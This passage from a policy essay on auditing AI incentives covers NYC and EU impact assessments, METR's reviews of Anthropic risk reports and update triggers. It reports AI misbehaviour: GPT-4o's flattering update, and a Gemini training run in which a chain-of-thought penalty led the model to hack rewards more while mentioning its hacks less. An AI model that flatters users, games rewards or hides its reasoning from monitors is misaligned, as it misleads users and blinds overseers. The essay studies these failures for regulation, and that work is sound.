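The city's enforcement didn't fill the gap. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited it in December 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". DiNapoli's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers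 hadn't disclosed their use of AI. The department has since promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law was still in effect in August 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

An authority that reads only the analyses it receives would repeat the department's mistake. The official should start with companies that filed no analysis, buy or borrow their products, and ask for the training records of any product that seems to adapt to its users. The model clause helps because its scope depends on those records, so a company can't exempt itself by describing its recruiters' habits.

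### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act gives a similar task to the organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, a deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system
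- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

It then sends the results to the national authority.

A public school could describe most of this for the tutoring program fairly easily. The head teacher knows which children will use it, how many evenings a week they will use it, and who answers parents' letters. To describe the risks, the school has to rely on the company's instructions for use. These must cover the program's intended purpose, its accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that create risks. Only the technical documentation has to state what the program is designed to optimise for. The school may also rely on an assessment the company has already done, and if that assessment left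 out the drills, the school's will too.

The school needs only a paragraph in the instructions, not the training code: "This program scores higher when pupils become familiar with the form of the quiz questions. Check their understanding with problems in a form they have not practised." A teacher could act on that within a week. The company can write this paragraph only if it has done the incentive analysis, so the company has to be the one required to do it.

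### Criticisms of self-assessment

New York's record supports the criticism that organisations draw the boundaries of an assessment to suit themselves. Critics also say that staff learn to fill in the form instead of thinking about the product. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) add in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that the "impacts" an institution measures are constructs that stand in for harm and can come to differ from the harm people suffer. This is the problem of proxies again, since a company can lower its impact score by improving its answers without reducing the harm.

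Critics also complain that no outsider has to challenge the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even Local Law 144, which requires an independent auditor, leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In 2026 the state's auditors also examined how New York City's own agencies use AI, and City & State (2026) reports criticism of the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools.

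Finally, a bad result may have no consequence. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a tool's impact ratio but does not require them to stop using the tool if the ratio is low, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst accepts much of this. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he separates two aims of these assessments. One is to make companies consider harm early and reduce it. He expects them to do this poorly at first, because they will interpret the duty in ways that protect profits and limit liability. The other is to build up records that help governments write better rules, which can succeed even if many companies comply only partly. He also argues that assessments can gradually change an organisation from within. Engineers and researchers were already developing their own ways of documenting data and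 models, and a legal duty that fits those practices can strengthen them until people do the work with less enforcement.

At the tutoring program, change from within might start with one engineer who has always disliked the Friday quiz. Before the duty existed, that engineer had only a hunch to support asking for a slower and more expensive exam. Now a colleague has to sign a statement that drills earn 14 points more than hard problems. Change of this kind is plausible, but the product manager whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed thought companies would first have to change what they reward their own staff for.

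Selbst's case for learning is stronger, if somebody reads the analyses. A regulator could call in a random sample every year. After reading fifty analyses of educational software, it would know which routes competent designers usually find, and that would help it recognise what the next one has left out.

### A checklist for the assessor

The company's diagram is persuasive because it is the only one on the table. Before opening it, the authority's expert should draw one from the product description and then compare the two. The differences are the first things to ask about. After that, the assessor can work through these questions:

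| Question | Evidence to request | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stated objective match the training code? | The reward function, its weights, and logged rewards | The formula doesn't reproduce the logs |
| Are business metrics included? | Records of the last few decisions to ship or drop a version | Managers chose versions by a number that is missing from the diagram |
| Does each missing arrow have support? | Pilot data, published studies or expert opinion | "We have seen no evidence of this effect", when nobody looked |
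| Did the company test the paths it says it blocked? | Results from versions with the path open and closed | The company changed the reward and assumed the behaviour would follow |
| Could the test have found the problem? | The smallest detectable effect, and results from a version trained to misbehave | Only "no significant difference" |
| Does each incentive lead to an entry in the hazard analysis? | The loss scenario, or the reason why the incentive is harmless | A long list of incentives and no decisions |
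| Would any result have stopped release? | A limit, and the name of the person who decides, both dated before the test | A limit set afterwards, or none |

An assessor can answer the first question with a spreadsheet, by using the formula in the analysis to calculate the reward for each of a hundred logged sessions and comparing it with the reward in the log. A pupil with a quiz mark of 74 and 35 minutes of use should have earned 81. If the log shows 84, the program's reward includes something that the analysis omits, perhaps a bonus for coming back the next day.

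Business metrics are harder to find because they may not appear in the code. If the company keeps whichever version brings in more subscription renewals, the diagram needs an arrow to renewals from everything that makes a parent renew, which probably includes an inflated quiz mark. The people who know about these metrics work in sales and product management, so an assessor who interviews only engineers will miss them.

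When a company says it has blocked a path, its repair may be plausible but untested. For example, it may have replaced the Friday quiz with an independent exam and removed the arrow from familiarity to the mark, even though the exam repeats its question forms every year, so familiarity can still raise the mark. The comparison of trained versions described earlier would show this, and the assessor should ask for it even when the repair looks obviously sound.

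The company's answer about what result would stop the release is the most revealing. A team that meant its analysis to influence the product will have argued about where to set that limit, and will have emails that record the argument. If the proposed limit would allow any result the product could realistically produce, the analysis only describes the product and doesn't test it.

### A weak entry and an adequate one

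Both entries below concern the easy drills. The test results are invented, like the earlier figures.

| Part of the entry | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Route to a higher score | The program may encourage repeated practice | Easy sums → familiarity with the question form → quiz mark → reward |
| Size | Low | Drilling earns 14 points more than hard problems. The advantage disappears only if hard problems produce a quiz mark above 76; the pilot gave 62 |
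| People most exposed | All users | Pupils who close the program after a mistake |
| Prediction | None | The program gives easy sums to pupils who have mastered them at least 10 percentage points more often than a version with the familiarity path cut |
| Test | Pupils rated the program 4.6 out of 5 | 52% against 31%, with 360 pupils for each version. The 95% interval for the difference is 14 to 28 points, and the gap appeared in all five pairs of training runs |
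| Change | Teachers can monitor progress | An independent exam with new question forms replaces the quiz. After retraining: 33% against 31%, with an interval from 5 points fewer to 9 more |
| Limit | None | Release waits unless the whole interval lies below 10 points. The head of product signed this before the first test |
| Open question | None | Easier quizzes may explain part of the original gap |

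Everything in the weak entry could be true. Its 4.6 rating may be a symptom of the problem, since pupils like getting nineteen out of twenty sums right. But no test result could contradict the entry, so the official can only ask for another one.

The adequate entry makes the company look worse at first glance, because the company admits that the program drilled pupils who had nothing to gain from it and leaves a question open. If officials inspect companies more after candid entries and say nothing about vague ones, companies will soon send vague entries. An authority should therefore judge an analysis by whether the company could have found the problem and what it did next, and never rank companies by how many incentives they report.

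An official can still question the adequate entry. An overall difference of up to 9 points could hide a small group of pupils whom the program drills constantly, so the company should report the figures for the most exposed pupils separately.

### Access, expertise and trade secrets

To assess a fractions tutor, the assessor needs someone who can read training code and someone who has taught fractions. The tutor's reward formula fits on one line and a competitor would learn little from it, so a company that calls it a trade secret is probably trying to avoid embarrassment.

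EU officials may nevertheless have to wait to see the code. Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests and checks, or found them insufficient. Under that rule, officials would compare the diagram with the code last, although the comparison takes little effort and ought to come first. They could get around this by requesting logged rewards as data. A new duty could also require companies to hand over the reward function separately from the rest of the code.

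Developers of the most advanced models have better reasons for secrecy, because rivals may gain a great deal from learning how they build their rewards. Few outsiders can judge those methods. Anthropic's dealings in 2026 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, are an example of outside review under those conditions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and another is that the company has considered the right threats. This structure lets a reviewer accept one claim, reject another and see how that affects the conclusion.

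Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

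An assessor should record the reason for each conclusion and what would make it no longer hold, because these matter more than whether the reviewers agreed with the company. If a system is safe only because its ability is limited, as with a tutoring program trained too briefly to discover drilling, the conclusion that it is safe no longer holds once that ability improves.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the conclusions did not change. Even this limited access was useful, because the internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that read only public summaries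 would have overestimated the safeguards.

METR had more access for two documents it published in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the conclusions, but they know roughly how much is missing. This level of disclosure is a sensible minimum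 for any published summary of a confidential analysis.

Outside criticism can also improve the argument itself. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about an earlier report from February 2026, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) then issued an updated review, in which it anticipated changes to the public report. This process had no legal force, so it worked only because Anthropic chose to take part. If the law required such analyses, the company should not be able to block outside review.

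In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR, doubts that checking companies' claims is the right place to start. Cotra argues that the claims are too broad to cleanly verify or disprove, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators are too friendly to companies. The point about vague claims is right, even though an evaluator naturally favours more work for evaluators. It applies to the weak entry above as much as to claims about losing control of AI, and it is a reason to demand a refutable prediction before anyone argues about auditing. Companies can already make such predictions about ordinary products, but there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risks Cotra discusses.

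### Making companies bet on their own products

Even a skilled assessor knows less about the product than the company does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme to make use of the company's extra knowledge. A company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that determines how much revenue it may earn, depending on how its model performs in the regulator's test. The regulator designs the licences so that a company with a non-compliant model expects to lose money, while a company with a compliant one can expect a profit. Companies with non-compliant models therefore keep themselves out of the market, whereas New York's law let employers exclude themselves from the rule and go on using the tool.

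To adapt this to the tutoring program, suppose the rule is that more than 60% of pupils must be able to solve an unfamiliar problem at the end of a term. The company pays €10,000 and its licence starts at that value. The regulator then tests randomly chosen pupils one at a time. After each test, the value is multiplied by

1 + λ(h − 0.6),

where h is 1 if the pupil solves the problem and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the company's bet. With λ at 0.5, each success multiplies the value by 1.2 and each failure by 0.7. If exactly 60% of pupils can solve the problem, the expected change is zero. If 80% can, the licence grows by an average of 10% per pupil and has an expected value of about €67,000 after twenty pupils, before any cap. If only 50% can, it shrinks by an average of 5% and ends at about €3,600. A company that knows its program mostly teaches drills would rather keep its fee.

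Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can keep out every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only if the set of forbidden results is closed and convex. Convex means that any mixture of forbidden results is also forbidden. Suppose a regulator bans programs that give easy sums more than 80% of the time, because pupils learn nothing, or less than 20% of the time, because pupils give up. A company could give half its pupils only easy sums and the other half only hard ones. Overall, 50% of the sums would be easy, so the company would pass even though it had served every pupil badly. The regulator can prevent this by checking each pupil's share of easy sums and counting how many pupils fall outside the range.

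In their simulation of this trick, a provider mixed three forbidden patterns of results in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately granted a licence, while one that also ruled out mixtures did not.

Another experiment used photographs of land birds and water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds were shown against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. The fee was 15 and the cap 250. The licence of a model trained to resist this shortcut rose to the cap, while that of an ordinarily trained model never recovered the fee. The two models performed about equally on easy pictures, and nearly all the difference came from hard ones, such as a water bird on land. A test therefore needs hard cases, and the regulator can use an incentive analysis to decide which ones to include.

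No regulator has tried such licences, and the experiments are small. The scheme assumes that a company cares about expected profit from the licence, but a large platform might accept losing the fee in order to launch. It also needs an agreed measure of harm and a test sample that reflects real use, which a model that can detect tests could undermine. The scheme measures results rather than designs, so it can't replace the analysis. But a regulator could apply the same principle without the mathematics by asking the company to name a prediction in its own analysis and accept a delayed launch if the test contradicts that prediction.

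## How to keep the analysis accurate after the design changes

Suppose an official accepts the tutoring company's analysis in September. An independent exam has replaced the Friday quiz in the reward, hard problems now earn more than drills, and the test results agree with the analysis. By January the analysis could still be wrong. The company may have changed the reward, the training code may not match the design on paper, the program may have kept learning, or conditions at the school may have changed. The first two have already happened at large AI developers.

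### The company changes the reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed. The company trains its chatbot on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had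 been keeping flattery in check.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a flattering answer scores 10 points less than a frank one on the main signal. Adding user ratings raises the flattering answer's score by 6 points, so the frank answer still leads by 4. Improving the model's memory instead has the same effect, because the model knows what each user likes to hear. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 2, but an engineer who tested each change separately would see no problem.

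OpenAI did test the combined model before launch, and the automated results were generally good. But none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. Its safety tests mostly checked for harm that a malicious user could do. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a trial on a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version. OpenAI launched it based on that trial and later called this the wrong decision.

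The trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A good result was therefore likely whether the answers were better or only more flattering.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

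An incentive analysis could have caught the main problem before training began. An answer affects how a user feels, the feeling affects the rating, and the rating now affects the reward, so the graph test shows an incentive to please the user. Williams and colleagues had already published their experiments on chatbots trained with such ratings, and OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. The analysis would have given OpenAI a testable prediction, for instance that the new model would endorse users' mistaken claims more often than a version trained without the ratings. The analyst could not have known how large the effect would be, and might have overlooked the role of memory. Even so, OpenAI would have found a failed sycophancy test much harder to overrule than a few testers' feeling that something was off.

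OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to publish more about each update. These are sensible changes, but they all apply to a model OpenAI has already trained. They don't include working out what a new reward signal would encourage before training on it.

### The code departs from the design

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model scores well through a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

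Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose main figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

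If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, there were 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it openly discussed fell only from 89 to 80. So the model was hacking more and openly discussing a much smaller share of its hacks.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run did not contribute to any production model, so it did not harm users. It was also small, and the size of the effect might differ in a larger run.

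An analysis of the code as it ran would have predicted this, but a pre-release analysis of Google's intended design would have missed it, because that design had no arrow from the written reasoning to the reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, honest work earns 5, and the penalty is 6. A shortcut that the model discusses openly earns 4 points, which is less than honest work earns. A shortcut that the model doesn't mention still earns the full 10, so the penalty discourages discussing shortcuts more than it discourages taking them.

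Anthropic and OpenAI have made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. A smaller error of the same kind had already affected one of them, Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding that earlier error. OpenAI discovered its own mistake only when it built an automatic detector and scanned its past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

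If three of the best-resourced developers can be wrong about what their own systems are rewarded for, a small software company can be too. The assessor's check described earlier, which recalculates logged rewards from the stated formula, would catch an unlisted bonus, but a hidden input needs a second check. The company takes a finished training example, replaces the part that the grader should ignore with neutral text, and runs it through the real scoring code again. If the reward changes, the diagram is missing an arrow from that part to the reward. The company can automate this check and run it on a few hundred examples every time training starts.

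### The system keeps learning

If a system learns during use, its analysis can become outdated even when nobody changes the design. The diagram may still be correct, but the figures and test results describe an earlier version of the system.

Suppose the exam board that supplies the tutoring program's independent exam has only ten question forms and reuses them. In September the program has marks from only one exam, which is too little data to predict which forms will recur. By March it has marks from six exams, and it starts drilling students on the forms that come up most. A test in September would have missed this incentive even though it already existed.

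Regular retraining has similar effects even if the system learns nothing between updates. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that a retailer retrains on the latest twelve months of job applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the tool's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the tool also learns from how well new staff perform, its earlier rankings determine which applicants it has performance data on.

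For this cause, the company has to repeat the behaviour tests and compare the current version with the one it originally tested. A comparison with last week's version would miss slow drift. If the share of easy sets rises by half a percentage point a week, each weekly change looks small, but after a year the share is 26 points higher.

### The setting changes

Schnurr also describes a hospital that uses several AI systems in sequence. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, so its alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed it.

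Something similar could change the tutoring program's incentives. Suppose the school adopts an AI agent that plans homework and gives more time on the tutoring program to pupils whose marks are rising. The program's diagram gains a chain: marks → homework plan → minutes of use → reward. Any way of inflating marks now raises the reward twice, once directly and once through the extra minutes. The tutoring company may not hear about the agent unless the school tells it. The company's instructions should therefore name the connections that would invalidate the analysis, so that a head teacher knows when to report one.

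New tools and new users can have the same effect. If the company lets the program send reminders to pupils' phones, the program can influence minutes of use even when the pupil hasn't opened it. If the company sells the program to adults who pay for themselves, flattering feedback may affect renewals directly, because the learner is now the customer.

### Reward Reports

The main proposal for a document that keeps up with such changes is the "living" record described in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022). The record covers what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, and what they have learned since releasing it. It is meant for any system that developers update repeatedly from data, including those that don't formally use reinforcement learning.

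Developers already publish model cards, which briefly summarize a trained model's purpose and performance. Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why a new model card for each version would not be enough. First, the effects of successive updates can undermine earlier efforts to prevent harm. Second, a model card doesn't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it, or what evidence would prove them wrong. Third, the model behind a fixed interface can change without the knowledge of the people who rely on it. This would happen to the tutoring company if it rented a language model to write its exercises and the supplier replaced the model without telling it.

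A Reward Report has six sections:

1. System details: who owns the system and when they deployed it.
2. Optimisation intent: what the designers want, how they measure it, and how it might fail.
3. Institutional interface: whom the system affects and how those people can object.
4. Implementation: the reward, the data and the algorithm.
5. Evaluation: how the designers tested the system and how far those tests resemble real use.
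6. System maintenance: how often the designers will revisit the report, which events will make them do so sooner, and a change log.

The change log sets the format apart from most other documentation. Each entry gives the date of an update, the reason for it, and what the designers learned from the system in use. For the tutoring program, an entry might read: "10 January. Raised the weight on minutes from 0.2 to 0.5 because pupils were leaving after one set. Expected effect: four more minutes a session, no change in exam marks." In March the company could compare that expectation with the actual results.

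The paper's main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and its appendix covers a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic control project. It also uses a chatbot as a running example. The chatbot's situation is the conversation so far, its actions are its replies, and the user's responses determine its next situation. The reward comes from several sources, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Gilbert and colleagues add that a chatbot may keep influencing users long after a conversation ends. The version with this example is dated March 2023, two years before OpenAI added the same ratings to GPT-4o's training. A change log for ChatGPT would have required someone to record that addition and what the ratings might encourage.

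Companies appear to have made little use of Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues set up a public collection and invited contributions, but no major developer is known to keep a report on its own products. This is unsurprising, because the reports are voluntary and record a company's mistakes in chronological order.

Even a carefully written Reward Report would not replace an incentive analysis. It records the objective and how the system might fail, but it includes nothing like the graph tests or a list of everything the system could benefit from influencing. The two would work well together, since the analysis would provide predictions and the report would show when they stopped holding.

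Gilbert and colleagues also want to remove the boundary between what designers specify in advance and what they evaluate afterwards. That could weaken an incentive analysis, because its predictions are useful only if the company can't edit them after seeing the results. The company should therefore update a living document by adding dated entries, never by overwriting old ones.

### Legal tools for later changes

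Existing laws deal with changed products in several ways:

| Tool | What triggers it | Would a changed reward count? |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification (EU AI Act) | A change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Yes, if it creates a new risk or increases an old one |
| Pre-determined changes (EU AI Act) | A change to a learning system that the provider assessed and documented in advance | It escapes a new assessment only if the provider covered it in advance |
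| Post-market monitoring (EU AI Act) | Sale of the system, after which monitoring continues for its lifetime | It triggers nothing itself, but its effects may show up in the data |
| Predetermined change control plan (US medical devices) | A change described in a plan that the regulator has authorised | Only if the plan describes it; otherwise the ordinary rules on changed devices apply |

A high-risk system that is substantially modified legally counts as a new system, so it needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr notes that the concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product law. In the Commission's guide to that law, the criteria include whether the hazard has changed or the risk has grown. The guide also allows a company to reuse tests and documents for anything the change doesn't affect, which makes a second assessment much cheaper than the first.

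Increasing the weight on minutes doesn't change the tutoring program's intended purpose of teaching mathematics. The change therefore counts as substantial only if it was unplanned and affects compliance, for example by creating a risk the company hasn't dealt with. It should count if the company has calculated that drills now earn more than hard problems. A company that has never done that calculation could, in good faith, describe the same change as a small adjustment. Companies therefore need something like an incentive analysis to decide whether they need a new assessment.

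Schnurr leaves a closely parallel case unresolved, in which a personnel department uses a vendor's settings page to adjust the weights that a hiring tool uses to rank candidates. The tool's risks may have changed even though its code and training data have not. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples, and suggests sorting changes by where in the system they occur. The proposed categories include new training on human feedback, which would cover the GPT-4o update, but there is no separate category for a changed objective. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines.

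Those guidelines could borrow from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under that guidance, the test is whether a software update opens a new way to attack the product or makes a known attack more likely or more damaging. For AI systems, the equivalent test would be whether an update gives the system a new way to raise its score by influencing people, or lets it gain more from an existing one.

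The rule on pre-determined changes lets a provider avoid repeated assessments of a system that learns after sale, as long as the changes stay within limits it has already assessed. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. The tutoring company could write that the weight on minutes "may vary between 0 and 5" and never have to reassess a change within that range. An official should accept such a range only if the company has analysed and tested the system at the range's most dangerous end.

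Under post-market monitoring, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, so this is the only one of the EU tools likely to detect the school's homework agent. Whether it also detects drills depends on what the plan measures. If the tutoring company monitors only quiz marks and complaints, it could miss the drills, because marks will rise and pupils will be content.

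US law has stricter rules on pre-determined changes for medical devices. Manufacturers normally need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, they have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application for the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe each planned change, include a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

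The guidance also asks manufacturers to consider how the planned changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o came from such a combination of changes. Plans typically suit changes like retraining on new scans with the same target. A new reward would need its own entry and test. The main difference from EU law is that an outside expert reads the plan before anyone relies on it. Under EU law, nobody outside the tutoring company would have to read its range of weights before launch.

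### When to update the analysis

The SEC's proposal for brokers would have required new testing before any "material" change, leaving the firm to judge what is material. Firms can misjudge this, as OpenAI did when it expected the April update to be fairly subtle. A better trigger is an event that appears in the company's records, regardless of how important anyone thinks it is.

| Trigger | What to update | Example from the tutoring program |
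|---|---|---|
| A term or weight in the score changes, or the company starts choosing versions by a new number | The figures, and the diagram if there is a new term | The weight on minutes moves from 0.2 to 2 |
| Logged rewards don't match the stated formula | Pause training, then correct the code or the analysis | The log contains a bonus for daily use |
| The system can do or observe something new | The diagram and graph tests | The program can send reminders to phones |
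| New kinds of people use the system, or another system acts on its output | The diagram, then the tests on the people affected | The homework agent starts using its marks |
| The company switches to a more capable model or trains for much longer | The behaviour tests | A supplier replaces the model that writes exercises |
| A monitored figure leaves the range the company tested | The behaviour tests, then whichever prediction failed | Easy sets for pupils who have mastered the form rise from 33% to 45% |
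| A year passes with no other trigger | A review of the whole analysis | Drills that once cheered pupils up now bore them |

The GPT-4o update would have set off the first trigger because it added a reward signal. Google's accident would have set off the second, but only if someone was checking the grader's inputs.

Suppose the tutoring company, with its independent exam in place, raises the weight on minutes from 0.2 to 2. This exceeds the threshold of 1.5 calculated earlier, so drills again score higher, by 125 points to 120. The diagram stays the same, so a rule that required updating the analysis only when new arrows appear would not cover this change.

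A move from 0.2 to 0.5 is less serious because hard problems would still have a 10-point advantage, down from 13. The company should record the new figures but has little reason to repeat a large trial.

It could also settle such cases in advance, as a device maker does with a change control plan. The threshold of 1.5 assumes that drills hold pupils for ten minutes longer than hard problems do. If the real difference is fifteen minutes, the threshold falls to 1. A cautious plan might therefore allow any weight up to 0.5 and require tests on a version trained at 0.5. Raising the weight always favours drills, so if that version does well, versions with lower weights should too.

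The company should finish updating the analysis before it tries the new version on real users, because the trial already exposes those users and may decide which version the company keeps. Schnurr explains that the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to Schnurr, it is uncertain how this applies to routine trials of updated models on some of a product's users.

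The model clause proposed earlier already requires an analysis before a provider trains on a new objective. It says nothing about the other causes, so it needs one more paragraph:

> 8. The provider must log every change to the score, with its date, reason and expected effect, before training on it. It must update the analysis when the system gains new abilities or information, when different people or other systems begin to respond to it, and when logs or monitoring contradict the analysis. It must keep every earlier version of the analysis and the log.

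### Systems that retrain every week

Requiring companies to redo the whole analysis at every update would create far too much work for some products. If the tutoring company retrains its program weekly, it produces 52 versions a year. At 30 hours each, in line with the earlier estimate, the writing alone would take 1,560 hours, most of one person's working year. Five pairs of training runs for each version would add 520 runs. One comparison per version, with 360 pupils on each side, would require more than 37,000 pupils. The company would learn nothing new from nearly all this work, because retraining on the same reward rarely gives the program a new way to earn it.

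Automatic checks are enough in most weeks. Software can confirm that the reward formula is unchanged, recalculate a sample of logged rewards, repeat the test for hidden inputs, and measure how often the program gives easy sets to pupils who have mastered them. These checks cost little to run once an engineer has set them up. A full test is necessary only when one of the triggers occurs.

Weekly checks create false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of raising one when nothing is wrong, the company can expect two or three a year, and staff may learn to ignore them. Requiring two bad weeks in a row would reduce that to roughly one every eight years if the weeks were independent, but the real rate would be higher because many of the same pupils appear in both weeks. It would also take a week longer to catch a real problem. That delay seems acceptable for teaching fractions, but it would be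 too long for a chatbot with 500 million weekly users.

The duty also must not delay repairs. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the old version the next day. A rule requiring a fresh analysis before every change would have kept the flattering model in use for longer. A company should be free to return at once to a version that already has an accepted analysis. It could also make a new emergency change, such as OpenAI's revised instructions, before analyzing it, then complete the analysis within a fixed period, perhaps two weeks. The period has to be short because temporary fixes that seem to work tend to become permanent.
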